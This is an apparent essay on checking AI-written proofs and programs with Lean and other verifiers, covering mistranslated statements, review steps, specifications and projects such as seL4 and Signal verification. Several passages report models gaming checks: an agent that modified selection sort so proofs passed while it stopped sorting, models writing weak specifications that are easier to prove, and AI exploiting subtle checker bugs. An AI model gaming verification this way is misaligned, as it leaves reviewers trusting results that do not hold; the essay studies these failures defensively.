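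An attempt by Meta is better evidence of the difficulty in practice. In spring 2026 it announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community soon objected. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the only results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were ones already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other models. Newer models translate textbook statements more reliably, so a repeat of the project would probably do better.

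### Comparing the two versions piece by piece

One remedy is to ask a model to look for mismatches. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two estimates in OpenAI's paper, and it found each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. At that speed, a model could go through a hundred lemmas in under six hours. GPT-6 Astra also identified the relevant pages of the paper and parts of the Lean code, so a person could check its findings.

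The prompts named the lemma or the bound and included a concern that the translation was unfaithful, so this is not a test of how well models find mismatches by themselves. We don't know how many mismatches Astra would miss without such a hint, or how often it would wrongly flag a harmless difference in notation.

It is better to prevent mismatches before the proving starts. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a document into passages and links each one to a Lean declaration. It first drafts only the statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. A model reviews each draft against the source and either approves it or sends it back. The system then locks the approved statements and proves them one at a time.

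With this design, a prover could not replace four derivatives with five, because it would have to prove the locked estimate or fail. It would also fail at the false factorisation of the cubic if that step had its own declaration. However, the reviewer is another model and may approve a bad statement. The prover can also use a different argument from the paper's within each lemma, so a true lemma would pass even if the paper's proof of it were wrong. Splitting the proof into smaller lemmas makes this less likely but adds statements to compare with the text.

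Bastounis and colleagues argue that if a model translates the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, someone must still check that the new text matches the Lean proof and that its reasoning matches the original paper's. The second check is unnecessary if the new text replaces the paper, but the first is still needed.

OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists mathematically. The company gave the 1,147-page written proof to a committee of physicists, who withheld it but later released the Lean code. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations from the code, according to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. Lean can't confirm that these explanations describe the code correctly.

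### Checking the written text itself

All these methods compare two versions of a proof. A controlled natural language removes the need for a second version, because software can check the text people read. It is a restricted part of English with fixed sentence patterns, each with an exact meaning. Older systems such as Mizar and Naproche work this way, and *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for proofs that language models write.

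The writer produces a document in LaTeX, the format mathematicians normally use, with sentences such as "Let …", "Assume …" and "Then …". Visored parses each sentence, works out what every symbol refers to, and keeps a list of the variables and facts so far. A solver then tries to derive each new claim from these facts, using rules from a library. The solver has a limited computing budget because it should fill in only the small steps that a textbook would omit. If the solver fails, Visored reports which part of the text caused the problem. Visored also rejects expressions that may be undefined, so a writer can use 1/x only if Visored can derive that x is not zero. This is the cautious policy that the theorem about ambiguity does not rule out.

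In this style, the wrong proof about the cubic might read:

```
Let x ∈ ℝ.
Assume x ≥ −1.
The goal is to prove x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.
We have x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)².
Then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0.
```

The fourth line is false, so a correct solver can't derive it, and the writer would get an error message about that line. A model could still repair the proof, but only by changing the text that people read.

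An example from Zhai and colleagues shows how a Visored text differs from an ordinary Lean proof. To show that (1/2 + 1/3)(1/2 − 1/3) = 5/36, the Visored text first rewrites the product as a difference of squares, then as 1/4 − 1/9, and finally as 5/36. In Lean, the single tactic `norm_num` proves the result, which confirms the answer but doesn't check any intermediate equations a student might have written.

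To test the prototype, the researchers gave Claude 244 contest problems from miniF2F with their statements already in controlled English. Claude wrote proofs and revised them using the error messages, with no limit on the number of attempts. It obtained accepted proofs for 222 (91%) of the problems, but for only 7 of the 20 olympiad problems. When Visored could not follow a routine step, the researchers often added a rule for it, so they developed the system on the same problems they used to evaluate it. They present the result as a measure of what the language can express, not of performance on new problems.

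Visored's verdict also depends on more software than a Lean proof does, because its parser, rules and solver all have to be correct. Visored can translate an accepted proof into Lean for the kernel to check, but the Lean version is typically about 250 times as long as a handwritten one, and in extreme cases 25,000 times. The researchers spent several months on this translation. They have since stopped developing the prototype and are building a successor.

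The current rules cover mostly elementary mathematics. They don't include the general inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, let alone the analysis in OpenAI's paper. Patrick Massot's Verbose Lean instead lets people write Lean proofs with commands in controlled English.

A stronger solver would make Visored more useful, but it would also weaken the check on the argument. If the solver could prove the inequality for the cubic without help, a writer could put any true but irrelevant equation in the fourth line, and Visored would accept the text even though the conclusion would not follow from the reason given.

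## What must a person still read before accepting a result?

A mathematician deciding whether to accept a theorem published with a Lean proof doesn't have to read the proof, because the Lean kernel can check it. But someone still has to find out which theorem the kernel checked and what assumptions the proof relies on.

### A review in five steps

The steps below start with the informal claim because a reader who reads the formal statement first can easily come to believe it is what they meant all along.

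| Step | Errors it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended claim | A narrower or different result under a familiar name |
| 2. Read the formal statement and every definition it uses from outside the library | Mistranslations, contradictory hypotheses, bad definitions |
| 3. List the axioms | Unfinished proofs, assumed results, reliance on the compiler |
| 4. Run the check again independently | Code that doesn't compile, theorems that skipped the kernel, bugs in one checker |
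| 5. Decide whether the explanation needs a referee too | Wrong written arguments, missing credit |

Writing the claim down first helps when the announcement is broader than the theorem. International Business Times reported Alpöge's statement that his proof also confirms the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which it called "a much broader version" of the original, but the certified theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions. A reviewer who had written down which functions they cared about would notice the difference.

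A Lean file may also cover only part of a claim. Timothy Chow gives an example in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on a Lean forum. Two researchers claim to have proved that two important classes of computational problems, NP and PSPACE, are the same, and say they have formalised part of the proof. Chow doesn't expect the proof to be correct, and Lean's acceptance of one part would not settle whether the whole proof is correct.

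In the second step, it isn't enough to read the lines that begin with `theorem`. Jason Rute, who started the discussion, warns that someone can put inconsistent variables before the theorem. Here is how that could work with the twin prime conjecture:

```lean
variable (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0)
include h

theorem twin_primes :
    ∀ m : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > m ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
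```

The statement after `theorem twin_primes` is a correct translation of the conjecture. But the first two lines add the hypothesis that some natural number n is below 0, and anything follows from that. In a long file, these two lines could be hundreds of lines above the theorem. The command `#check twin_primes` displays the full statement, including the hypothesis `h`.

The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, but people forget to run it. In 2025 a reader noticed that some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model for writing Lean proofs, were invalid. When a certain search tactic failed, a bug in an old version of Lean could fill the gap with `sorry` without giving a warning. Niels Voss, who recounts the episode in the same discussion, says `#print axioms` would have revealed the `sorry`. Another participant, Boris Alexeev, had posted proofs without knowing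 that they used `native_decide`.

A reviewer may still accept a proof that uses an extra axiom. The company Harmonic used `native_decide` in its solutions to the 2025 olympiad, so Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, checked each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, if a bit scary. Rute can imagine accepting a proof that assumes an important earlier theorem that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

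How thorough the fourth step should be depends on who might be trying to deceive the reviewer. Chow distinguishes a state with almost unlimited resources, an AI model that has no bad intentions but is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs, and a person who won't admit to being wrong. For a file from a careful colleague, one clean run and a list of axioms are probably enough. I would use several current checkers if the proof came from a model trained to get proofs accepted, or if money depended on the outcome. When someone proposed in 2024 to pay automatically for Lean proofs, forum members immediately found several ways to cheat.

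Reviewers without a large computer can rely on other people's runs if those people are independent of one another. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

A reviewer who only needs the theorem can stop after the fourth step. The fifth step is for a reviewer who wants to borrow a lemma from the written paper, teach the argument or publish it, and who therefore has to read the explanation, including its references, as carefully as if refereeing any other paper.

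### Eight and a half years or an afternoon

Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines. A person who read 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need eight and a half years to finish it, and would have to remember lemmas from the first year while reading in the eighth.

The target is much shorter. With its hypotheses written as arrows and one variable renamed, Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis is:

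```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, s = -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 →
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The third line excludes the known zeros and s = 1. In the last line, `s.re` is the real part of s. A reader will want to check the 1/2 in this line, because 1/2 is 0 for natural numbers. Here it means one half, because `s.re` is a real number.

The reviewer still has to know what `riemannZeta` is. Its Mathlib definition is hard to read because it goes through integral transforms, but the reviewer can read two Mathlib theorems instead. One is that `riemannZeta s` equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1. The other is that the function is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Complex analysis shows that only one function on the plane without the point 1 has both properties, so the reviewer can be sure that `riemannZeta`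 is the zeta function without reading the definition.

Suppose Alpöge's five main theorems, and everything a reviewer wants to read around them, come to 200 lines. Reading them at 1,000 lines an hour takes 12 minutes, and a reviewer who spends fifty times as long on each line needs ten hours. A proof ten times longer would take more computation to check, but the reviewer would have nothing more to read.

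The de Bruijn factor, which compares the length of a formal proof with that of the informal one, is a poor guide to how much work a reviewer must do. A post on Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science. Such proofs would then take a lot of work to write, but a theorem about familiar objects could still have a short statement.

### When the definitions are new

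Most of this saving disappears when a result introduces many new definitions. If the statement of a theorem about a new kind of space depends on 300 definitions that aren't in Mathlib, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each will need 50 hours to read them. The reviewer is also more likely to miss an error. If each definition has an independent 1% chance of containing an error the reviewer overlooks, the chance of at least one such error is about 10% with ten definitions and 95% with 300.

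New definitions also take longer to check than old ones. Mathematicians already know what the zeta function should do, so they can test a formal version of it against facts they trust. There may be no such facts about a new object, so the reviewer has to judge whether the definition captures the idea.

Even well-known open problems often need definitions that Mathlib lacks. In December 2025 Joseph Myers pointed out in the forum discussion that Formal Conjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean files for such definitions. These files serve the whole collection, so nobody has to read all of them to review one result. Myers wants to move the generally useful definitions into Mathlib, where more people would check and use them. A future reviewer could then treat them as library definitions.

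Chow expects ordinary papers to be harder to review than famous problems. If an author claims to have checked a lemma from a preprint in Lean, the average referee will struggle to confirm that the formal lemma matches the one in the paper, even if the author is honest and helpful, because nobody else has written a formal version of the lemma to compare it with. Elliot Glazer thinks the best advice for such a referee is probably to consult a Lean expert.

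### Standards for releasing a proof

Rute started the discussion because he thought the Lean community was not ready for many proofs from outsiders and AI systems. He asked for clear documentation of what counts as a proof, a thoroughly tested Comparator, and challenge files that import nothing beyond Mathlib. The community already had a help page called "Did you prove it?", but several participants had never heard of it. Alexeev thought the page should emphasize mistranslated statements more, the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. Kevin Buzzard doubted that advice would reach the people who need it most, because they believe whatever their language model tells them.

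At that time Rute did not know whether anyone used Comparator. Seven months later, on 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, with a 249-page paper, Lean proofs and challenge files for Comparator. The company noze describes the release in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The file `formalization.yaml` lists twelve main theorems, each with its Lean name, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. noze concludes that anyone checking the translation has twelve statements to read rather than 249 pages.

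This is an improvement, but the reviewer may have to read more than the twelve statements. One result is an example of a group that is not sofic, which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. Unless Mathlib defines sofic groups, the reviewer also has to read a definition. The ten results come from areas as far apart as quantum games and sphere packing, so few people could judge all twelve statements alone. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so OpenAI wasn't claiming that a person had reviewed the formalisation.

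Some designs make it obvious what a person has to read. Metamath Zero, a proof assistant built to withstand deliberate cheating, keeps statements and definitions in a separate file from the proofs. Challenge files do the same for Lean. Glazer suggests a website where anyone can paste in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and get either congratulations or the first error in the proof. The submitter could not change the statement.

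Library maintainers have reasons to ask for more than an acceptable proof. Myers notes that a definition may need some lemmas before people can be confident it means the right thing, and many more before it is convenient to use. It may also be too specialised for Mathlib. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with its thousands of repeated statements, can be acceptable as a proof but unsuitable for Mathlib.

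### What journals and the Clay Institute ask for

The most broadly supported proposals for publishing are in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. It calls on authors to include a section disclosing the tools they used, give precise references and provide formal proofs where feasible. The human authors remain responsible for the correctness of the arguments and citations.

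Alper and colleagues also suggest rules that organisations might adopt for results from automated tools, including human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification when appropriate, and outside review before submission. Many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosure, but Alper and colleagues want professional societies to take the lead on rules for publishing and reviewing. If a journal required a human description of the central arguments, a Lean library with a four-page note would probably not meet that requirement.

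Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich, who co-wrote the declaration, has tried a stricter form of disclosure. He published a solution that GPT-5 had found to an open problem and labelled every paragraph as written by a person or by AI, with links to the prompts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that this takes a lot of time and that the line between the two isn't always clear, for example when a person corrects a model's text. I think labelling the statements Lean has checked would be more useful to reviewers, because they can skip the proofs of those statements.

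The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules are older and require more than Lean can provide. A solution must normally appear in an internationally recognised, refereed mathematics journal, though the institute's board may accept another form of publication if its scientific advisers recommend it. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. The institute also decides whether to appoint a committee of experts to examine it. According to HeadTopics, the institute has moved the Riemann Hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to a list of "active" ones.

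The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that it had drawn up the rules "in a pre-AI era". International Business Times reports that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize for a proof that relied heavily on Claude. The rule about general acceptance made sense when experts accepted a proof because they understood it. Experts accepted this proof within days because of the Lean check, though hardly anyone understands the proof yet.

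### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians object that certainty was never the main purpose. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and James Maynard are among them. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then studied the new methods and simplified them over the years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and they fear that mass-producing answers could harm that understanding.

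The Navier–Stokes paper is a good example of the concerns raised in the declaration, although the declaration doesn't mention it. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the 166-page proof was correct, mainly because the Lean code compiled, but they had learned little from it. Maynard said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, but he expects it to be useful after "some serious re-writing". Tristan Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper", though he was also in a dispute with OpenAI about the result.

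The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Two of them replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind and so has a stake in the question, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He thinks it may take many people to interpret a machine's proof, and that this would force them to decide what is worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, also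 doubts that the profession has put understanding first, because he thinks it has not taken good care of its students and ideas.

Despite the tone of the exchange, both sides want people to understand the proofs. They differ mainly about whether it matters that certainty now comes before understanding. For some purposes it doesn't matter. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and these became unconditional as soon as the proof was certain. Other benefits have to wait until people understand the proof. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that a proof would complete a dictionary between different branches of mathematics, but only if it was both correct and understood.

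There is some evidence that explanations do follow. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found an unexpected construction for the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart, and the model showed that the number can be as large as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ above zero. According to noze, nine mathematicians then wrote a 19-page companion paper, and one of them, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof was an ordinary written one that experts could read, so this case doesn't show that people can extract an explanation from Lean code. For Navier–Stokes, Lei and Ren completed their readable account about two months after the announcement.

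The Riemann Hypothesis is a harder test. Techno-Science reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations, and Alpöge has said he hopes to simplify and explain the argument himself. It isn't clear how long a complete written version would be. Alpöge mentioned more than 250,000 pages, but International Business Times reports that he later apologised for a joke about that figure. As of December, nobody seems to have published a full explanation.

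Someone who gets stuck while explaining a proof that has passed a Lean check knows that the theorem is true, so they won't spend years on a false one. But people still have to want to explain these proofs. The medallists write that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" without mathematicians who are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. The most famous problems will have enough volunteers, but most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are unlikely to get two months of an expert's time.

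## Can the same method check programs that models write?

Few people will want to understand the proof that a sorting routine works, so an unreadable proof is less of a loss here than in mathematics. But someone has to specify what the routine should do, and a proof assistant cannot check whether that specification is right.

### Specifying a sorting program

The specification of a program usually has two parts. The *precondition* is what the program may assume about its input, and the *postcondition* is what must be true when it finishes. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} combines them: if P holds and the program C runs to the end, then Q holds afterwards. For example, if x and y are integers,

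{x > 4} y := x + 1 {y > 5}

is true. To prove it, we work backwards. For y to exceed 5 after the assignment, x + 1 must exceed 5 before it, which means x must exceed 4.

A sorting program needs no precondition, because any list of numbers can be put in order. An obvious postcondition is that the output is in order. Here is a Lean program with a proof that it meets this specification:

```lean
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

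theorem badSort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no element is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns the empty list, which is in order because it has no elements. Lean correctly accepts the proof. The specification should also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
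def SortSpec (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that both lists contain the same elements the same number of times. `badSort` fails this specification on any non-empty list. A weaker addition, such as requiring only that the output have the same length as the input, would let a program return a list of zeros.

### Why loops need invariants

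Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and swaps it into the next position. It turns 4, 1, 3 into 1, 4, 3 and then into 1, 3, 4. Let k be the number of positions it has already filled.

A test runs the program on one list, but a proof has to cover lists of every length, and the loop makes more passes on longer ones. The proof therefore uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. By induction, it is still true when the loop ends.

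The invariant "the first k elements are in order" is too weak to prove selection sort correct. It is true at the start, when k is 0, and at the end it implies that the whole list is in order, but we can't prove that every pass preserves it. If the list is 2, 5, 1 and k = 2, the first two elements are in order, but the next pass leaves 1 in third place, so the first three are not. Selection sort never reaches this state, but the invariant doesn't rule it out.

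We can rule it out by adding that none of the first k elements is larger than any later element. The next element placed is then at least as large as those before it. It is also the smallest remaining one, so the strengthened invariant still holds after the swap. We also add that the list is a rearrangement of the input, which every swap preserves. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies the full specification. The loop ends because k goes up by one on each pass.

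### Solvers, proof assistants and model checkers

Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus is a tool for verifying Rust programs. In both, the programmer writes the specification and invariants next to the code, and the tool translates them into logical formulas for an automatic solver. The programmer doesn't have to write most proof steps, but the solver and the translation become part of the trusted base. The Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* describes how the foundation uses Verus on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal and Tor rely on.

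In a proof assistant, someone has to supply the proof. Lean is also a programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Why Lean?*), so a program and its proof can be in the same language. For programs in other languages, a tool has to translate the code first. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes translating cryptographic Rust code into Lean and having two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, prove that it meets its specification. But the theorem is about the translated code, so a mistake in the translator could hide a bug in the Rust code.

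A model checker explores the states that a system can reach and, if it finds an error, reports the steps that lead to it. It could check selection sort on all 3,906 lists of at most five numbers between 1 and 5, but would miss a bug that appears only in lists of six numbers. A proof can cover systems of any size. Companies typically use model checking to find errors quickly and to verify systems of limited size, according to *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2025).

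### Who writes the specification?

A language model can write the code, the invariants, the proof or the specification. The check fails if an invariant or proof is bad or if the code violates the specification, but a bad specification can let incorrect code pass.

Suppose a user asks a model to sort orders by date, and the dates look like 03/04/2026. If the model interprets this as 4 March, it will probably do so in both the code and the specification, and the proof will succeed. A European user who meant 3 April will get the orders in the wrong sequence. If someone else had written the specification, it might have disagreed with the code, and the failed proof would have exposed the ambiguity. A model that has to get a proof accepted may also write a weak specification, because it is easier to prove.

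*May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports models' scores on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4%, sound and complete specifications for 51.0%, and successful proofs for 3.6%. A sound specification permits no wrong output, and a complete one permits every right output. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is complete but not sound, because it also permits ordered lists with the wrong elements. The proof score is out of date, since general-purpose models have become far better at Lean, but better proofs don't fix a wrong specification.

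A language model can also change the program to make it easier to prove correct. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches*, had several systems turn written requirements for selection sort into a formal model. One system, Event-B Agent, repairs its formal model whenever a proof fails. To prove that the sorted part stays sorted, it allowed the swap only if the smallest remaining element was already in the right place. The proof then worked, but the program got stuck on lists that weren't already sorted. Like `badSort`, it avoided producing an unsorted list only by not sorting at all.

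Wang and colleagues found the same problem across all 27 systems they tested. Event-B Agent fully proved 94.1% of the requirements but scored only 0.487 out of 1 for following the expected sequences of operations. A simpler agent proved 77.8% and scored 0.629. Their own method, which first plans the cases as a tree and checks that they leave no gaps, proved 90.3% and scored 0.697. All three methods used GPT-5.4 mini, so a stronger model might make fewer such repairs.

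One precaution is to lock the specification before the model starts. In *Maestro* (2026), the agent that writes the code may edit only the marked parts of a file, which exclude the specification and the theorem. The agent must also choose an efficient algorithm, which `SortSpec` doesn't require.

But people don't have to write every specification inside a program. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that receives specifications for the functions other programs call, plus a fixed library of trusted facts. CryptoProver generated the internal specifications and the proofs in 11.4 hours for $467, without changing the code that runs. If an internal specification is wrong, the system can't use it to prove the specifications it received, just as a false lemma can't complete the proof of a theorem.

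### Proofs for an operating-system kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, and people verified it in Isabelle. This took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof for some 10,000 lines of C code, according to He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. They tested how many of seL4's theorems a small language model could prove. People had already written the theorem statements.

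One of these theorems is about capabilities, tokens that give a program permission to use something, such as a piece of memory. Its precondition is that two capabilities are valid and that the kernel's objects contain no dangling pointers (references to things that no longer exist). The program swaps the two capabilities, and the postcondition is that there are still no dangling pointers. The human proof has three steps. The main one uses `wp`, a tactic that works backwards from the postcondition as we did with y := x + 1. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 misused `wp`, invented lemmas, and still failed after several rounds of error messages.

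He and colleagues therefore trained the model Mistral-7B to predict the next proof step from the current goals, using 181,887 examples from existing seL4 proofs. The harness has the model generate 128 candidate steps at a time. If Isabelle rejects one, the harness tries other tactics or replaces invented lemma names with the most similar real ones. It also searches for counterexamples to the remaining goals so it can drop branches that no proof could complete. If the search fails, the harness runs Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic proof tool, on the most promising goals.

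The system proved 2,167 theorems and failed on 692, a success rate of about 76%, slightly below the 77.6% in the abstract. Sledgehammer alone proved 1,124. But the system proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36% of the lines of human proof, so most of the proof writing is still left to do.

The researchers also report that the system reduced the effort of writing proofs by 71.1%. To estimate this, they gave it the first part of each human proof and had it finish the rest. They measured lines rather than hours, and nobody worked with the system during the test, so real savings could be quite different.

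The prover didn't cause 23 of the 241 failures on one part of the test. In those cases, the search reached a goal with a genuine counterexample. He and colleagues think an assumption usually got lost when the benchmark's creators extracted these theorems from seL4.

Researchers have since used general-purpose models on larger projects. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. AI agents, at first using Claude Opus 4.6, proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust.

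### Proofs for distributed protocols

In a distributed protocol, several computers coordinate by sending messages, and errors may appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order. Suppose the computers pass around a token, and only its holder may edit a file. We want to prove that two computers never hold the token at once.

"At most one computer holds the token" is true but doesn't work as an invariant. It allows a state where one computer holds the token while a message carries a second token to another computer. When the message arrives, two computers hold tokens. A stronger invariant is that the number of holders plus the number of tokens in transit is one. Sending a token lowers the first number by one and raises the second by one, and receiving it does the reverse, so the total doesn't change.

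Zhou and Tripakis tested models on 26 proofs of this kind in TLA⁺, a language for describing such systems. The invariants came with the tasks, so the models didn't have to find them. When models wrote whole proofs, the best completed 4 of the 26 and most completed none, largely because of syntax errors.

The researchers then had the models propose only intermediate claims, in a fixed format. A program converted these into TLA⁺, and automatic provers checked that the claims implied the goal. If the provers couldn't prove a claim directly, the model split it further. With this method, 87% of GPT-5's output had valid syntax, compared with 16% when it wrote whole proofs. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 13 proofs. But the automatic provers completed 10 without any language model, once a simple program specified which definitions to unfold.

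*July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes Cobblestone, a system for proving theorems from Rocq projects. The next table compares these results with Cobblestone's, but the tests differ too much in difficulty to rank the results.

| Test | Language | Who wrote the specification | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks | Lean | Model | 51.0% of specifications sound and complete |
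| Wang and colleagues, 27 systems | Event-B | Model, from detailed written requirements | 94.1% of requirements proved, often with wrong behaviour |
| CryptoProver, two libraries | Rust with Verus | People for outer functions, model for internal ones | Both verified |
| Cobblestone, four sets of projects | Rocq | People | Up to 58% of theorems, with outside hints |
| He and colleagues, 2,859 theorems | Isabelle | People | About 76% |
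| Zhou and Tripakis, 26 protocols | TLA⁺ | People, including invariants | 50% |

### What people review and what tests still find

At the launch of a large verification project in April 2026, Tegmark (2026) summarised the division of labour in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. People write the specifications, agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. People then check whether the proofs are readable, easy to maintain and fast enough to run.

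One of his examples is a function in curve25519-dalek that stores a large number in five 64-bit pieces and reduces it modulo a prime p. The code is optimised for speed, so it is hard to see whether it is right. The specification is much easier to review. It requires the output to equal the input modulo p, and both the output and each of its five pieces to stay within fixed bounds.

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that a proof covers every input that meets the precondition. No set of tests can do this, but tests can find problems that a proof doesn't address. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* therefore goes too far when it calls verified programs such as seL4 "bulletproof" in practical terms.

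Tests can reveal a wrong specification. A faulty change to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of Linux, once made cryptographic keys guessable. If a specification required only that a key have the right length and format, a guessable key would meet it. Generating thousands of keys and looking for repeats could expose the problem.

Tests also measure speed. A program that tries every ordering of a list until it finds a sorted one satisfies `SortSpec`, but twenty numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings, so the program could take 77 years even at a billion orderings per second.

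A proof also usually assumes that the processor and any unverified libraries behave as documented. Running the whole program on real machines tests these assumptions and may also exercise code that the proof leaves out. CryptoProver, for instance, verified the portable version of curve25519-dalek but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

### Verifying Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. People had verified parts of its code before the recent AI projects. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company helped Signal verify new code that protects messages against future quantum computers. A proof may not apply after the code changes, so Signal reruns these proofs whenever a developer submits a change, according to iTnews' *Comms app Signal adds quantum-proof encryption protocol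 layer*.

Signal Shot is a public challenge to verify much more. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) reports that it was announced at a workshop in Paris in April 2026. Lean FRO (2026) describes it as a joint effort with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation in Lean. The first stage has two parts, one to prove that the protocols are secure in the abstract and the other to prove that individual Rust functions meet their specifications. The second stage connects the two parts, and the third covers how the app manages sessions and combines protocols. In April the organisers were still asking volunteers for specifications and proofs of individual functions, and they don't seem to have announced the completion of any stage since.

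In November, Google DeepMind announced that its system, AlphaProof Code, had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, 2026). The work took four weeks. People and models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one (ETV Bharat, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Gemini agents then wrote the proofs and flagged about 1% of the code for people to look at again.

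The theorems cover, for example, whether past messages stay secret after someone breaks into a phone, and whether later messages become secure again. They apply to the compiled program, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. However, the agents had to describe in Lean how the processor and parts of Linux behave. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) reports that the proof is about 6.5 million lines long and depends on some 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description being correct. Checking those lines at 20 an hour would take one person 1,300 hours, most of a working year.

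To test the specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code. The system proved both faulty versions insecure. This is a good test because a specification that was too weak might have allowed the bugs, but two bugs are a small sample.

The researchers verified a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole app, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They assumed that the low-level cryptographic functions meet their specifications. The program was compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors, and the theorem doesn't automatically carry over to another processor or a new version of the code. Signal Shot's proofs about the Rust source wouldn't be tied to one processor, but they would rely on the compiler being correct.

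DeepMind is releasing its specifications and proofs for others to use, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*. Chaudhuri said there was still "a long distance to go" before the method could work for all the world's software.

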